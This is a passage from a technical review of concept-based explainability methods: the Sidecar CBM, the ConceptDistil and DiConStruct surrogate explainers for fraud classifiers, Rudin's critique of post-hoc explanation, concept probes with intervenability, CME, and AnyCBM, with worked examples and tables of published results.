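The fall in coverage is roughly consistent with deleted labels being counted as false. That would explain why almost no photograph passed the 0.75 threshold when three quarters of the labels were missing. It would also explain why the standard CBM did so badly, because $g$ would receive ten zeros for nearly every photograph.

Two other results don't fit. With half the labels missing, the top score should be about 0.50 and the switch should hardly ever open, but it opened for 42% to 45% of the images on two datasets. With 75% of the labels missing, the standard CBM's concept F1 would be close to 0 if every true concept scored about 0.25 and the cut-off was 0.5, but two of its reported scores are 0.763 and 0.878.

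Real networks are not perfectly calibrated, which might account for part of the mismatch. *Large Loss Matters in Weakly Supervised Multi-Label Classification* (2022) found that networks trained with missing labels counted as false first learn the correct labels and later memorise the incorrect ones. If training stopped early enough, many true concepts could still have scores well above $1-m$. The number would depend on the length of training and could differ between datasets.

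These numbers fit better if deleted labels were replaced with 0.5. With half the labels missing, the top score is exactly at the threshold, so small differences between images determine whether the switch opens, which is consistent with a coverage of 42% to 45%. With three quarters missing, the top score of 0.625 is too low to open the switch but high enough to count as "present" at a cut-off of 0.5, so the concept F1 can stay fairly high. The standard CBM could still fail if $g$, which was trained only on ones and zeros, received raw scores such as 0.625 for the true concept and 0.375 for each of the others. This explanation is a guess that fits a few numbers, and nothing in the Sidecar paper confirms it.

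Under either treatment, the standard CBM would have been a weak baseline, because its training would have pushed $f$ to assign low probabilities to concepts that were present. The obvious check is to train $f$ only on the remaining labels, as Hu and colleagues do in their semi-supervised CBM, which applies the concept loss to the labelled images and the target loss to all of them.

This check would separate the effect of having few labels from that of having wrong ones. If a standard CBM trained this way scored 93% on LivingCIFAR10, the Sidecar CBM's advantage would shrink from 45 points to less than three. Such a score is plausible because many concept errors on this dataset are harmless (a cat mistaken for a dog is still living). If the standard CBM still scored about 50%, the shortage of labels would be the cause, and the case for a direct head would be much stronger. The check would also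 show what happens to the Sidecar CBM's coverage when nothing pushes the concept scores down.

A recent comparison on a larger dataset shows that the treatment of missing labels can change concept scores a lot without much effect on accuracy. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models with 4,751 concepts on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. An automatic detector searched each photograph only for the concepts on a list for its class. The model that counted all the other concepts as absent had an accuracy of 81.9%, and the one that left them out of the loss had 81.4%. But the second model gave scores above 0.5 to an average of 106 more of these unsearched concepts per image than the first. To test whether high scores were correct, the researchers asked people to check a sample of high-scoring concepts that the detector had not searched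 for, and 72.9% were present. They recommend treating missing labels as unknown.

The Sidecar switch always uses a threshold of 0.75, so it can't adapt to low concept scores as the final prediction could in the model that Shi and colleagues trained. If deleted labels did count as false, the scores could be corrected easily. Bekker and Davis show that dividing each score by the share of true labels that remain gives the correct probability. Dividing by 0.25 has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.19. The order of the scores for each concept is unaffected, so the scores from $f$ might still have distinguished very well between photographs that showed trucks and those that didn't.

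### An easy test with one threshold

Lockhart and colleagues report results for only one threshold. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the full performance of a selective classifier with a curve that plots error rate against coverage. For the Sidecar CBM, this curve would show how many more images it could explain at a lower threshold and how many of the extra explanations would be wrong. A coverage of 0.5% at a threshold of 0.75 could mean that $f$ had learned almost nothing about the concepts, or only that its scores were too low.

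The datasets also suit the design unusually well because every image has exactly one true concept. The experiment therefore couldn't test how the switch behaves when $f$ is confident about a bird's wings but not about anything else.

The concepts in these datasets also fully determine the target. If a photograph shows a horse, for example, it shows something living. The audit by Saralajew and colleagues showed that bird concepts are much less informative. Suppose that on such data the switch opened for 60% of the photographs, and that on those $g$ was right 40% of the time and the direct head 80%. The formula for the Sidecar CBM's accuracy then gives a score 24 points below its direct head's. The Sidecar CBM keeps the accuracy of an ordinary classifier only if it rarely uses its concepts or if the concepts are good enough to predict the target.

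Even the concept F1 would be harder to interpret for birds. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-wide concept labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A concept prediction could therefore be right by one set of labels and wrong by the other, an ambiguity that doesn't arise with trucks and horses.

Deleting labels at random is another simplification. Bekker and Davis point out that records are often incomplete in a systematic way. For example, patients with mild symptoms are less likely to see a doctor, so their cases are more likely to go unrecorded. Concept labels could have similar gaps if experts labelled the clearest x-rays first. An experiment with random deletion can't show whether a Sidecar CBM trained on those labels would explain the clear cases and abstain on the unclear ones, or be confident about unclear cases despite having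 seen hardly any labels for them.

A confidence-based switch may also fail when the training data contain a misleading shortcut. Steinmann and colleagues tested how well a CBM's confidence in its final prediction reveals its mistakes on the odd-or-even task. They measured this with AUROC, which is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect detector. Confidence scored 90.7% when one digit was rare in the training data, but only 65.7% on coloured digits, where colour was a misleading cue during training. A detector that compared each new image with the model's known mistakes scored 83.4% on the coloured digits, using a few examples that lacked the misleading cue. The Sidecar switch uses confidence in the concepts instead of the final prediction, so it might do better or worse. Lockhart and colleagues did not test it on data with a misleading shortcut.

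They did not run a user study either. Users might take a missing explanation as a warning to check the answer, which would be sensible if answers without explanations were wrong more often. They might instead trust all answers equally, or stop looking for explanations that appear once in 200 photographs.

Nobody appears to have published a replication. Steinmann and colleagues mention the Sidecar CBM in their review of earlier work, as a model that can drop its concept predictions when it has too little information, but they do not include it in their experiments.

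## Surrogate explainers beside a fixed fraud classifier: ConceptDistil and DiConStruct

A bank can't add a Sidecar CBM to a fraud classifier it already uses without training a new network. A surrogate explainer leaves the classifier unchanged. It is a second network that reads the same input, predicts the concepts, and combines them into a score trained to match the classifier's. The classifier still makes every decision, so accuracy stays the same, and every input gets a concept explanation. But the second network may reach the same score for different reasons, in which case its explanation doesn't describe the classifier.

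Researchers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company in Lisbon, have built two explainers of this kind. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) explains a classifier's score as a weighted sum of concepts. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) adds a graph of how the concepts influence each other.

### From a bottleneck to a surrogate

Feedzai's researchers began with something very close to a CBM. *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) describes a fraud system in which a model gives each payment a risk score. The system accepts low-scoring payments, rejects high-scoring ones, and sends the rest to fraud analysts. These analysts know a lot about fraud but usually little about machine learning, so "suspicious payment" is a more useful explanation for them than a raw data field such as "MCC=7801".

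Balayan and colleagues trained a network to predict such concepts and then use them to predict the fraud decision. They had no concept labels for their 9.3 million payments, so they made some from the fraud rules the system already used. If a rule fired because a customer had tried several cards in a week, the payment got the labels "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". Few rules described innocent behaviour, so the labels were poor for concepts such as "good customer history".

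In a follow-up, *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability*, Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021) explain that the decision should come after the concepts, because a network that learns the two in parallel may make decisions that are decoupled from its explanations. The risk is greater with a surrogate explainer, because the classifier it explains learned to make decisions without any concepts.

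Feedzai's researchers accepted the risk because the bottleneck reduced accuracy. Bento and colleagues compared three models, setting each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate payments:

| Model | Share of frauds caught |
|---|---|
| LightGBM | 68.31% |
| Ordinary neural network | 65.55% |
| Concept bottleneck network | 60.59% |

LightGBM adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, a method that often beats neural networks on data in tables. It has no hidden layer that could be turned into a concept layer. If the retailer replaced it with the concept network, 77 more of every 1,000 frauds would get through. Moreira and colleagues gave the same reason for explaining classifiers after the fact in a June 2024 seminar, where they wrote in their slides that CBMs trade performance on the main task against performance on the explanation.

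### A weighted sum of concepts

ConceptDistil has two parts. The first is a concept labelling model $f$, which takes a payment $x$ and gives each of six concepts a score between 0 and 1. The concepts are "good customer history", "high-speed ordering", "suspicious delivery", "suspicious device", "suspicious email" and "suspicious items". The second part is an attention network, which takes the same payment and gives each concept a weight $\alpha_j(x)$. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The imitated score is

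$$\hat{s}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_j(x)\, f_j(x)$$

Suppose there are only two concepts, "suspicious device" with weight 0.8 and "suspicious email" with weight 0.2. If $f$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the imitated score is $0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74$. The analyst sees which concepts $f$ detected in the payment and how much each contributed to the score, here 0.72 and 0.02.

Because the weights are positive, every concept adds to the fraud score, including evidence of innocence, a problem that Bento and colleagues do not discuss. A "good customer history" with a score of 0.8 and a weight of 0.3 adds 0.24 to the imitated fraud score. The attention network can avoid this by giving the concept almost no weight, but then a good history looks irrelevant even if it was the main reason for a low score.

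Let $s(x)$ be the classifier's own score and $c^j$ the label for concept $j$. The training loss is

$$L = \lambda\, L_S\big(\hat{s}(x),\, s(x)\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L_C\big(f_j(x),\, c^j\big)$$

The first term compares the surrogate's score with the classifier's score, not with whether the payment was fraudulent, so the surrogate also learns to copy the classifier's mistakes. Here $\lambda$ weights imitation, while in the joint CBM it weighted the concepts. Bento and colleagues trained about 400 models with different values of $\lambda$. Higher values improved imitation but made the concepts worse, and the best compromises were near 0.5.

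If both parts train together, the imitation loss also changes $f$. It can push a concept score away from the correct value because a wrong value makes the classifier's score easier to match. Bento and colleagues call this task contamination, and it resembles the leakage in jointly trained CBMs. They tried three ways of training:

- The default version trains both parts together and lets the imitation loss change $f$.
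- The "no gradient" version also trains them together, but blocks the imitation loss from changing $f$.
- The two-stage version trains $f$ on the concept labels first and then trains the attention network on its predictions, much like a sequential CBM.

### Concept teachers

The data consisted of about 5.5 million payments to an online retailer, 2% of them fraudulent. Bento and colleagues trained and tested the explainers only on the payments that an earlier fraud system had been most uncertain about, since these would most often need an explanation. That left 460,000 payments for training, 17,000 for validation and 107,000 for testing.

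Fraud analysts labelled the concepts in only 2,643 payments. The researchers used 1,934 of these to train "concept teachers", 203 to tune them, and 506 to test both the teachers and the explainers. The teachers were random forests, which are also made of decision trees. They estimated the probability of each concept for all 460,000 training payments, and the explainers learned from these estimates.

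Labelling 2,643 payments instead of the whole sample of around 500,000 reduced the labelling effort by a factor of about 190. This is a little over two orders of magnitude, although Bento and colleagues report more than three.

The teachers had a mean AUC of 75.72% on the 506 test payments. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random payment with the concept higher than a random payment without it, so guessing would give 50%. A neural network trained on the teachers' estimates reached 78.12%. Bento and colleagues attribute this improvement entirely to the larger training set, but part of it might come from the network being a different type of model.

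The teachers received information that the explainers did not, such as which fraud rules had fired and what an analyst had decided about the payment. This probably helped them label the concepts, but it could also have distorted the labels. If a teacher's input shows that an analyst rejected a payment, the teacher might learn to raise its estimate for "suspicious device" even when nothing was wrong with the device. The concept score would then be partly a fraud score, which would make the classifier easier to imitate and the explanation less informative. The published results don't show whether this happened.

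### How well ConceptDistil imitated the classifiers

Bento and colleagues measured fidelity as 1 minus the average difference between the two scores:

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\hat{s}(x_i) - s(x_i)\big|$$

They trained explainers for both LightGBM and the ordinary neural network. For comparison, they also trained one network only to imitate each classifier and another only to predict concepts:

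| Explainer | LightGBM: fidelity | LightGBM: concept AUC | Neural network: fidelity | Neural network: concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 91.43% | 76.43% | 97.10% | 77.16% |
| No gradient | 87.20% | 76.28% | 95.26% | 77.58% |
| Two-stage | 88.07% | 78.12% | 94.73% | 78.12% |
| Imitation only | 93.31% | – | 98.44% | – |
| Concepts only | – | 78.12% | – | 78.12% |

The default version imitated both classifiers better than the other two concept explainers did, as expected, because it was the only one that could adjust its concept scores to fit the classifier. This seems to have lowered its concept AUC by one or two points, but a difference that small could be noise, because only about 57 of the 506 test payments would show the rarest concept, "high-speed ordering". Bento and colleagues think the neural network was easier to imitate because the explainer is also a neural network.

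A fidelity of 91.43% means the two scores differed by an average of 0.086. It does not measure how many explanations were right or how often the explainer and the classifier agreed on a decision. A difference of 0.086 hardly matters for a payment scored 0.95, but it can change the decision for a payment near the threshold.

High fidelity can also be easy to achieve. If a classifier's average score were 0.05, an explainer that always output 0 would have a fidelity of 95%. Scores probably varied more in this sample of uncertain payments, but Bento and colleagues do not report the fidelity of a constant score, so it is unclear how much the explainers improved on one.

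The concept predictions were only moderately good, with an AUC of 77%. Given one payment with a concept and one without it, the model ranks the one without it higher almost a quarter of the time. So it can wrongly label a payment "suspicious device" even when it reproduces the fraud classifier's score exactly.

### The same score for a different reason

Even if an explainer matched every score exactly, its weights might not show how the classifier reached those scores, because the attention network computes new weights for each payment.

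Take the two concepts from before, with scores of 0.9 for "suspicious device" and 0.1 for "suspicious email". If the device has weight $\alpha$, the imitated score is

$$\hat{s} = 0.9\,\alpha + 0.1\,(1-\alpha) = 0.1 + 0.8\,\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the imitated score takes every value from 0.1 to 0.9. Three payments with identical concept scores could therefore get three very different explanations:

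| Classifier's score | Weight on device | Contribution of device | Contribution of email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Now suppose the classifier ignores the device and bases its score on the delivery address. The attention network receives the whole payment, including the address, so it can learn to predict the classifier's score and set $\alpha$ to match. Fidelity is then 100%, but an analyst who reads the explanation for the third payment will think the device caused the high score.

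With more concepts, even the classifier's exact score doesn't determine the weights. Suppose that "suspicious device" and "suspicious delivery" both have a score of 0.9, "suspicious email" has 0.1, and the classifier's score is 0.7. The device and the delivery must then have a combined weight of 0.75, but any split between them gives the same score. One explainer could attribute 0.675 of the score to the device and nothing to the delivery, and another could do the reverse. Both would have perfect fidelity and identical concept predictions, so neither measure could show which explanation was closer to the truth.

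This shows only what the design allows, not what the trained explainers did. However, the analysts' labels suggest that the six concepts leave out a lot of what the classifiers use. Analysts found a suspicious device in 20.63% of fraudulent payments and 8.75% of legitimate ones. "Suspicious delivery", the concept they found most often in frauds, was present in 30.95% of frauds and 20.16% of legitimate payments. If the concepts occurred independently, about 24% of frauds would show none of the five suspicious ones, and 55% of legitimate payments would show at least one.

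The default explainer nevertheless matched the neural network's scores to within 0.03 on average. Part of this match may be due to scores that were easy to guess. The rest probably depended on information beyond the true concepts, which could have entered through the attention weights or leakage into the concept scores. Training an explainer with the same weights for every payment would help separate these two routes, and DiConStruct includes such a version.

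### A causal graph over the concepts

ConceptDistil ignores any influence concepts have on one another. If an analyst wants to know what a customer's score would have been with a good history, changing that one concept may not be enough, because a good history might also make the device or the email address look less suspicious.

DiConStruct represents these influences as a graph. Each concept is a node, an arrow from one concept to another means that the first influences the second, and the imitated score is the last node. The arrows never form a loop, and none lead from the score back to a concept. The value of concept $k$ is

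$$c_k = h_k(\mathrm{PA}_k,\, u_k)$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_k$ stands for the concepts with arrows into $k$, and $u_k$ for everything else that affects it. A neural network reads the payment and produces one $u_k$ for each concept. The explainer then works through the graph, computing each concept after the ones that influence it, and finishes with the imitated score. The arrows can have negative weights, so a good customer history can lower the fraud score, which was impossible in ConceptDistil.

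The training loss has one term for the concept labels, one for the classifier's score and one that pushes the values $u_k$ to be independent of each other. If the values for two concepts rose and fell together, something missing from the graph would probably be influencing both. The independence term uses a second network, which is trained to distinguish real sets of $u_k$ from sets that mix values from different payments. If the values are independent, the network can't distinguish the two.

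Domain experts can draw the graph, but Moreira and colleagues used three algorithms that infer one from data, plus a simple graph they call trivial. They also assumed that the concepts were complete, meaning they contain all the information needed for the classifier's score. They call this a strong assumption, and the analysts' labels for the fraud data give good reason to doubt it.

### Attribution by counterfactuals

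To measure how much a concept matters for one payment, DiConStruct sets it first to absent and then to present, and recomputes everything that depends on it. The values $u_k$ stay the same, so the result describes the same payment with one fact changed. The effect of setting concept $k$ to $a$ is

$$E_k(a) = \hat{s}\big(x \mid do(c_k = a)\big) - \hat{s}(x)$$

and its attribution is $|E_k(0)| + |E_k(1)|$. The notation $do(c_k = a)$ means that the explainer fixes the concept's value and ignores the arrows leading into it. In practice, Moreira and colleagues use the 5th and 95th percentiles of the concept's values in the training data, because the explainer would never have encountered extreme values during training.

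Suppose the imitated score is 0.60 and the graph has an arrow from "good customer history" to "suspicious device". Setting the history to present might lower the device concept from 0.8 to 0.5 and the final score to 0.35. Setting it to absent might raise the score to 0.65. The history concept's attribution is $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$. In the real payment Moreira and colleagues use as an illustration, "suspicious device" had a high attribution and contributed most to the fraud score. The lack of a good history made the suspicious concepts that depended on it more likely.

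These counterfactuals describe the explainer, because changing a concept in its graph has no effect on the classifier. Moreira and colleagues argue that causes are easier to find for a classifier's score than for events in the world, since the input is the only possible cause of the score. The input does cause the score, but the classifier never computes the explainer's concepts. Their seminar slides cite the common cause principle, according to which, if two variables are statistically dependent, some variable influences both. Here the payment influences both the concept predictions and the classifier's score, so the two could be strongly related even if the classifier did not use anything the concepts describe.

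A device that really is suspicious can still affect the classifier through the data recorded about it. A developer could measure this effect by editing the device data and running the classifier again, then compare the change in score with the change the explainer predicts. Fidelity on unedited payments is much weaker evidence that the explainer predicts this effect correctly, because it doesn't show how the classifier responds when only the device data changes.

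The results for the different graphs show that fidelity reveals little about causes. On the fraud data, the versions of DiConStruct with fixed arrow weights had fidelities between 95.93% and 96.62%, whichever of the four graphs they used. Each graph could give an analyst a different causal explanation, and the fidelity scores would give almost no reason to prefer one over another.

### Why performance stays the same

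Moreira and colleagues tested DiConStruct on the fraud data and on CUB, the bird photographs, where the task was to tell warblers from other birds. They measured task performance as the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5%, which for fraud is the share of frauds caught when the system wrongly flags 5% of legitimate payments. In these results, the classifier on both datasets is a neural network:

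| Model | Birds: task performance | Birds: fidelity | Fraud: task performance | Fraud: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 67.33% | – | 47.47% | – |
| CBM trained as a surrogate | 79.05% | 93.90% | 63.35% | 96.19% |
| DiConStruct, fixed weights | 79.05% | 94.30% | 63.35% | 96.62% |
| DiConStruct, input-dependent weights | 79.05% | 98.79% | 63.35% | 99.27% |

Task performance is identical in the last three rows because the original classifier makes the predictions in all of them. An ordinary CBM gets the same benefit when it is trained to imitate the classifier instead of replacing it, so the improvement over the joint CBM comes from keeping the original classifier, not from the causal graph.

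The size of the improvement is also uncertain. On the bird validation data, the joint CBM did slightly better than the classifier (79.25% against 77.85%), and it fell behind only on the test data. It also used only seven bird concepts, which Moreira and colleagues chose because they were the most closely related to the classifier's score. One of these was "black eyes", which applied to 92% of warblers and 83% of other birds.

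The two figures for fraud may not be comparable. The joint CBM seems to have used the sample of uncertain payments, while the classifier's performance probably comes from the full test set. The main evidence is that LightGBM scores 68.31% in both papers, and Bento and colleagues measured it on the full test set. In their comparison on that set, the concept network was about 5 points behind the neural network, compared with 16 points here.

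### A surrogate that already knows the answer

The version of DiConStruct with the highest fidelity calculates new arrow weights for each input, partly from the classifier's score. Moreira and colleagues say this is why it imitates the classifier so well. On the fraud data, its fidelity was higher than the 97.86% reached by a network that was trained only to imitate the classifier and did not see the score. The difference was larger for LightGBM, where the versions that used the score reached more than 99% and the network trained only to imitate reached 90.75%.

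Giving the explainer the classifier's score is reasonable if the aim is to divide a known score among the concepts. But the explainer's fidelity is then no longer evidence that it can predict what the classifier will do, because it could learn whatever weights reproduce the score it received, as in the example with 0.9 and 0.1.

Moreira and colleagues also measured how much the attributions varied between inputs, because some explainers gave almost the same attributions for every input. Attributions varied more in the versions with input-dependent weights than in the others. The researchers treat this as a sign that the explanations are specific to each case. They may be, but an explainer that adjusts its weights to reproduce a score would also give varied attributions.

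The version with fixed weights can't adjust in this way, yet its fidelity on the fraud data was 96.62%, so a close match doesn't require flexible weights. If a constant score would have much lower fidelity, the concept scores must contain a lot of information about the classifier's score, and some of that is probably leakage. Moreira and colleagues expect the graph to reduce leakage but did not measure it. They suggest comparing against hard concept values in future work.

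DiConStruct measures concept quality by plain accuracy, which is as misleading here as it would have been in the Sidecar experiment. With fixed weights, DiConStruct predicted 82.58% of the concept values correctly on the fraud data. A model that always marked all six concepts as absent would score about 81.7%, judging by how often the analysts found each concept. The AUC that Bento and colleagues used is more informative.

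### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models they can understand instead of adding explanations to models they can't. She says a completely faithful explanation would be the same as the original model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If it is right 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which 10% of the explanations are wrong.

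A system with a surrogate explainer can detect some of these failures because it always has both the classifier's score and the explainer's. It could withhold the explanation whenever the two differed by more than, for example, 0.05, somewhat like the Sidecar CBM's abstention switch. This check would detect only poor imitation of the classifier's score. It would miss an explainer that matched the score for the wrong reason, and it would also miss failures in the version of DiConStruct that receives the score as input.

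In Rudin's example of a wrong reason, a model predicts from age and criminal history whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data she has studied, so a surrogate could imitate the model fairly accurately by using race. It would then attribute a prediction of arrest to the person being black, although the original model doesn't use race. Rudin thinks journalists at ProPublica may have made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. They fitted a simpler model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

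Moreira and colleagues say that DiConStruct will copy any bias in the classifier, and that analysing the explanations should reveal it. The example also raises doubts about this benefit, because a surrogate can attribute a score to something the classifier never used. A developer who removed "suspicious email" from consideration because of such an explanation might fix a problem the classifier didn't have and leave the real one in place.

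Rudin also disputes that accurate models have to be hard to understand, especially for structured data with meaningful features. A model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Payment records are structured data too, so her argument is a reason to try an interpretable fraud model before building a surrogate.

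Neither ConceptDistil nor DiConStruct responds directly to Rudin's paper. The closest thing to a reply is the table in which LightGBM caught 68.31% of frauds and the concept network caught 60.59%. That difference is a strong reason for a retailer not to switch to the concept network, but it doesn't refute Rudin, because Bento and colleagues tested only one kind of interpretable model. A short list of rules or a simple points system based on the original data might have done better or much worse than the concept network.

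*Position: In Defence of Post-Hoc Explainability* argues that explaining a model after the fact can support knowledge if the explanations are tested empirically, though it discusses scientific research rather than fraud. For ConceptDistil and DiConStruct, the most relevant test would be to edit payments and see whether the classifier responds as the explanation predicts, but neither paper reports doing this.

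The concepts may be useful to analysts even without that test. Balayan and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that a network can be trained with concepts without using their meaning, but they still expected the concepts to help people review payments. An analyst who sees "suspicious device" can check the device in the payment record, whatever the classifier did. But the analyst can't use that record to check a claim that the device contributed 0.72 to the score.

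## Concept probes that can change a trained classifier's prediction

Correcting a concept in ConceptDistil or DiConStruct changes the explainer's score but not the classifier's decision. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcinkevičs, Laguna and colleagues (2024) apply the correction to the classifier itself, so it can change the prediction. They train a small model, called a probe, to predict concepts from the classifier's activations, the numbers its neurons output for a given input. When a user corrects a concept, the method changes the activations so that the probe's output matches the correction, and the rest of the classifier computes a new prediction from them.

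The classifier makes every prediction itself, and every input gets concept scores. But a probe can find a concept in the activations even if the classifier never uses that concept, so the scores alone don't explain a prediction.

### Probing, editing and finishing the prediction

The method splits a trained classifier at one of its layers. The lower part $h$ turns the input $x$ into activations $z = h(x)$, and the upper part $r$ turns those into the prediction $r(z)$.

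The first step is to train the probe $q$ on a validation set with concept labels, made up of examples that the classifier did not train on:

$$\min_q \sum_i L_C\big(q(h(x_i)),\, c_i\big)$$

The main experiments use a linear probe, which scores each concept from a weighted sum of the activations.

In the second step, a user supplies a corrected concept vector $c'$. It keeps the probe's own values for any concept the user leaves alone. The method then searches for new activations:

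$$z' = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\; \lambda\, L_C\big(q(\tilde z),\, c'\big) + d(z, \tilde z)$$

The first term is small when the probe's output for the new activations matches the corrected concepts. The second term is the distance between the new and original activations, so it keeps the change small. A higher $\lambda$ puts more weight on matching the concepts. In the third step, the upper part computes the new prediction $r(z')$.

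Marcinkevičs and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a grizzly bear that a classifier misclassifies as an otter. The probe gives "fierce" a score of 0.08 and "timid" a score of 0.91. The user sets "fierce" to 1 and "timid" to 0, corrects two more concepts, and the prediction changes to grizzly bear. In an ordinary CBM, the user could have overwritten the concept values directly, but this classifier has no single neuron for "fierce", so the method has to search for suitable activations.

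### Intervenability

To measure how much such corrections help, Marcinkevičs and colleagues define a classifier's intervenability as the average drop in its loss:

$$I = \mathbb{E}\big[\,L_Y(r(z),\, y) - L_Y(r(z'),\, y)\,\big]$$

The average is over examples and a chosen way of correcting concepts, such as setting a random half of them to their true values. Suppose an edit raises the classifier's probability for the correct class, "grizzly bear", from 0.2 to 0.7. The usual loss, minus the logarithm of that probability, falls from 1.61 to 0.36, so this photograph contributes a value of 1.25 to the average. Intervenability is negative if edits make predictions worse on average.

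A value near zero could mean either that the classifier doesn't use the concepts or that it already represents them so well that the true values add no information.

Intervenability can also serve as a training objective, but not by itself. Because it is a difference, a classifier could raise it by getting worse at unedited inputs. Marcinkevičs and colleagues therefore combine it with the ordinary loss, using a weight $\beta$:

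$$L_Y(r(z), y) - \beta\,\big[L_Y(r(z), y) - L_Y(r(z'), y)\big] = (1-\beta)\,L_Y(r(z), y) + \beta\,L_Y(r(z'), y)$$

They set $\beta$ to 1 in their experiments, which removes the first term on the right. Fine-tuning then trains the upper part $r$ to predict well from activations edited with random corrections to half the concepts. The lower part and the probe stay fixed. This saves a lot of computation, but no term in the loss directly protects the accuracy of unedited predictions.

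### Accuracy and concept labels

The researchers compared the untouched classifier, the fine-tuned one and a joint CBM on artificial data, photographs and chest x-rays. The table gives their AUC before anyone corrects a concept. The numbers of labelled examples follow from the size of each dataset and the way the researchers split it:

| Data | Concept-labelled examples, fine-tuned | Concept-labelled examples, CBM | AUC, untouched | AUC, fine-tuned | AUC, CBM |
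|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.686 | 0.695 | 0.713 |
| Animals | about 7,460 | about 22,400 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | – | 0.879 | 0.873 | – |
| Chest x-rays | about 5,430 | about 43,400 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.765 |

The untouched classifier needs no concept labels for its predictions, only for its probe, which uses the same examples as fine-tuning.

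These are large validation sets, but much of the labelling took little manual work. The animal data have 85 concepts, and every photograph of a species carries the same values, so 50 species need only 4,250 judgements. A program extracted the 13 x-ray concepts from radiologists' reports, and a vision-language model labelled the 143 concepts for CIFAR-10. On the artificial data, which have 30 concepts, the researchers also tried much smaller sets, and edits still helped noticeably with just 50 labelled examples, or 1,500 concept values.

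Probing alone cannot change the original accuracy, because the classifier stays as it was until someone edits an activation. Fine-tuning can raise or lower it. Fine-tuning raised the AUC on the x-rays and lowered it slightly on CIFAR-10, while the small rise on the artificial data is well within the variation between runs. On the CUB birds, Marcinkevičs and colleagues report a visible loss of performance, which they attribute to a poor match between the concepts and what the classifier had learned. A developer worried about losing accuracy could keep both versions of the classifier's upper part and use the fine-tuned one only after a user corrects a concept.

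The gain on x-rays may come partly from extra data, since fine-tuning used target labels from examples outside the original training set. But the extra data can't be the whole explanation, because two other ways of retraining on the same examples lowered the AUC to 0.785 and 0.773.

Fine-tuning also made the predicted probabilities more accurate. On the artificial data, it reduced the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, from 0.460 to 0.285. That is still worse than the 0.25 a model would score by always predicting 50%, which is how often each class occurs in that data.

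### When corrections helped

The effect of correcting concepts varied a lot between datasets. Marcinkevičs and colleagues plot performance against the number of corrected concepts.

On artificial data where the 30 concepts fully determine the target, corrections improved the untouched classifier, but they helped the CBM considerably more. Fine-tuning the classifier closed most of that gap. In a second version, the target also depends on 90 concepts that no model receives. There the untouched classifier outperformed the CBM, as expected when the concept list is too short, and fine-tuning made corrections more effective while preserving that advantage.

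Corrections also helped on animals and birds when the classifiers had not been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning strengthened the effect on both, and the fine-tuned classifier did better than the CBM on animals.

On the x-rays, correcting concepts did not improve the untouched classifier's predictions, but after fine-tuning, corrections worked better than in the CBM. The target was whether the x-ray showed any finding, and most of the concepts, such as pneumonia or a fracture, are themselves findings. The upper part could therefore have learned simply to predict "finding" whenever any finding is written into the activations.

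### CME: reading concepts with few labels

*Now You See Me (CME)* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method that can read concepts from a trained network but cannot change its predictions. It trains a concept predictor at every layer and, for each concept, keeps the layer whose predictor is most accurate. It then trains a decision tree or logistic regression to reproduce the network's answers from the predicted concepts. CME is therefore a surrogate explainer that starts from the classifier's activations rather than the raw input.

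The surrogate needs few labels. On simple drawings, where the network had to recognise an object's shape, or its shape and size, 100 labelled images were enough for the surrogate to match the network's answer at least 99% of the time. On the CUB birds, with 15 labelled photographs per species (3,000 in all), it matched the network's answer 74.4% of the time. It identified the species correctly 70.8% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the network.

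Kazhdan and colleagues conclude that the bird network must rely on information outside the concepts. That is plausible, but misread concepts probably explain part of the mismatch, since a quarter of the test photographs had at least four misread concepts.

They also argue that learning 32 important concepts could make the network much more accurate, because logistic regression on the true values of those concepts identified more than 96% of the species. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because CUB's species-wide concept values almost determine the species, as Saralajew and colleagues showed in their audit.

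### AnyCBM: from activations to concepts and back

Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *AnyCBMs*, also keep the original classifier's weights unchanged, but they pass its prediction through the concepts. One new network turns the activations at some layer into concepts. Another turns the concepts back into activations for the same layer or a later one, and the classifier's remaining layers produce the prediction.

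With this detour in place, a user can change a concept directly, without a search. But with hard concepts, the activations can contain only the information in the concepts. The odd-or-even task has ten valid concept vectors, so the second network can produce at most ten different activation vectors from them, however varied the handwriting.

This seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. On the birds, the AUC was 90.5% for the original classifier, 90.3% with AnyCBM and 90.0% for a standard CBM. Corrections were about as effective as in the CBM. But two models with the same AUC can still give different answers for the same photograph, and Dominici and colleagues do not report how often AnyCBM agreed with the classifier it was built from. When the two disagree, AnyCBM's concepts explain its own answer, not the original classifier's.

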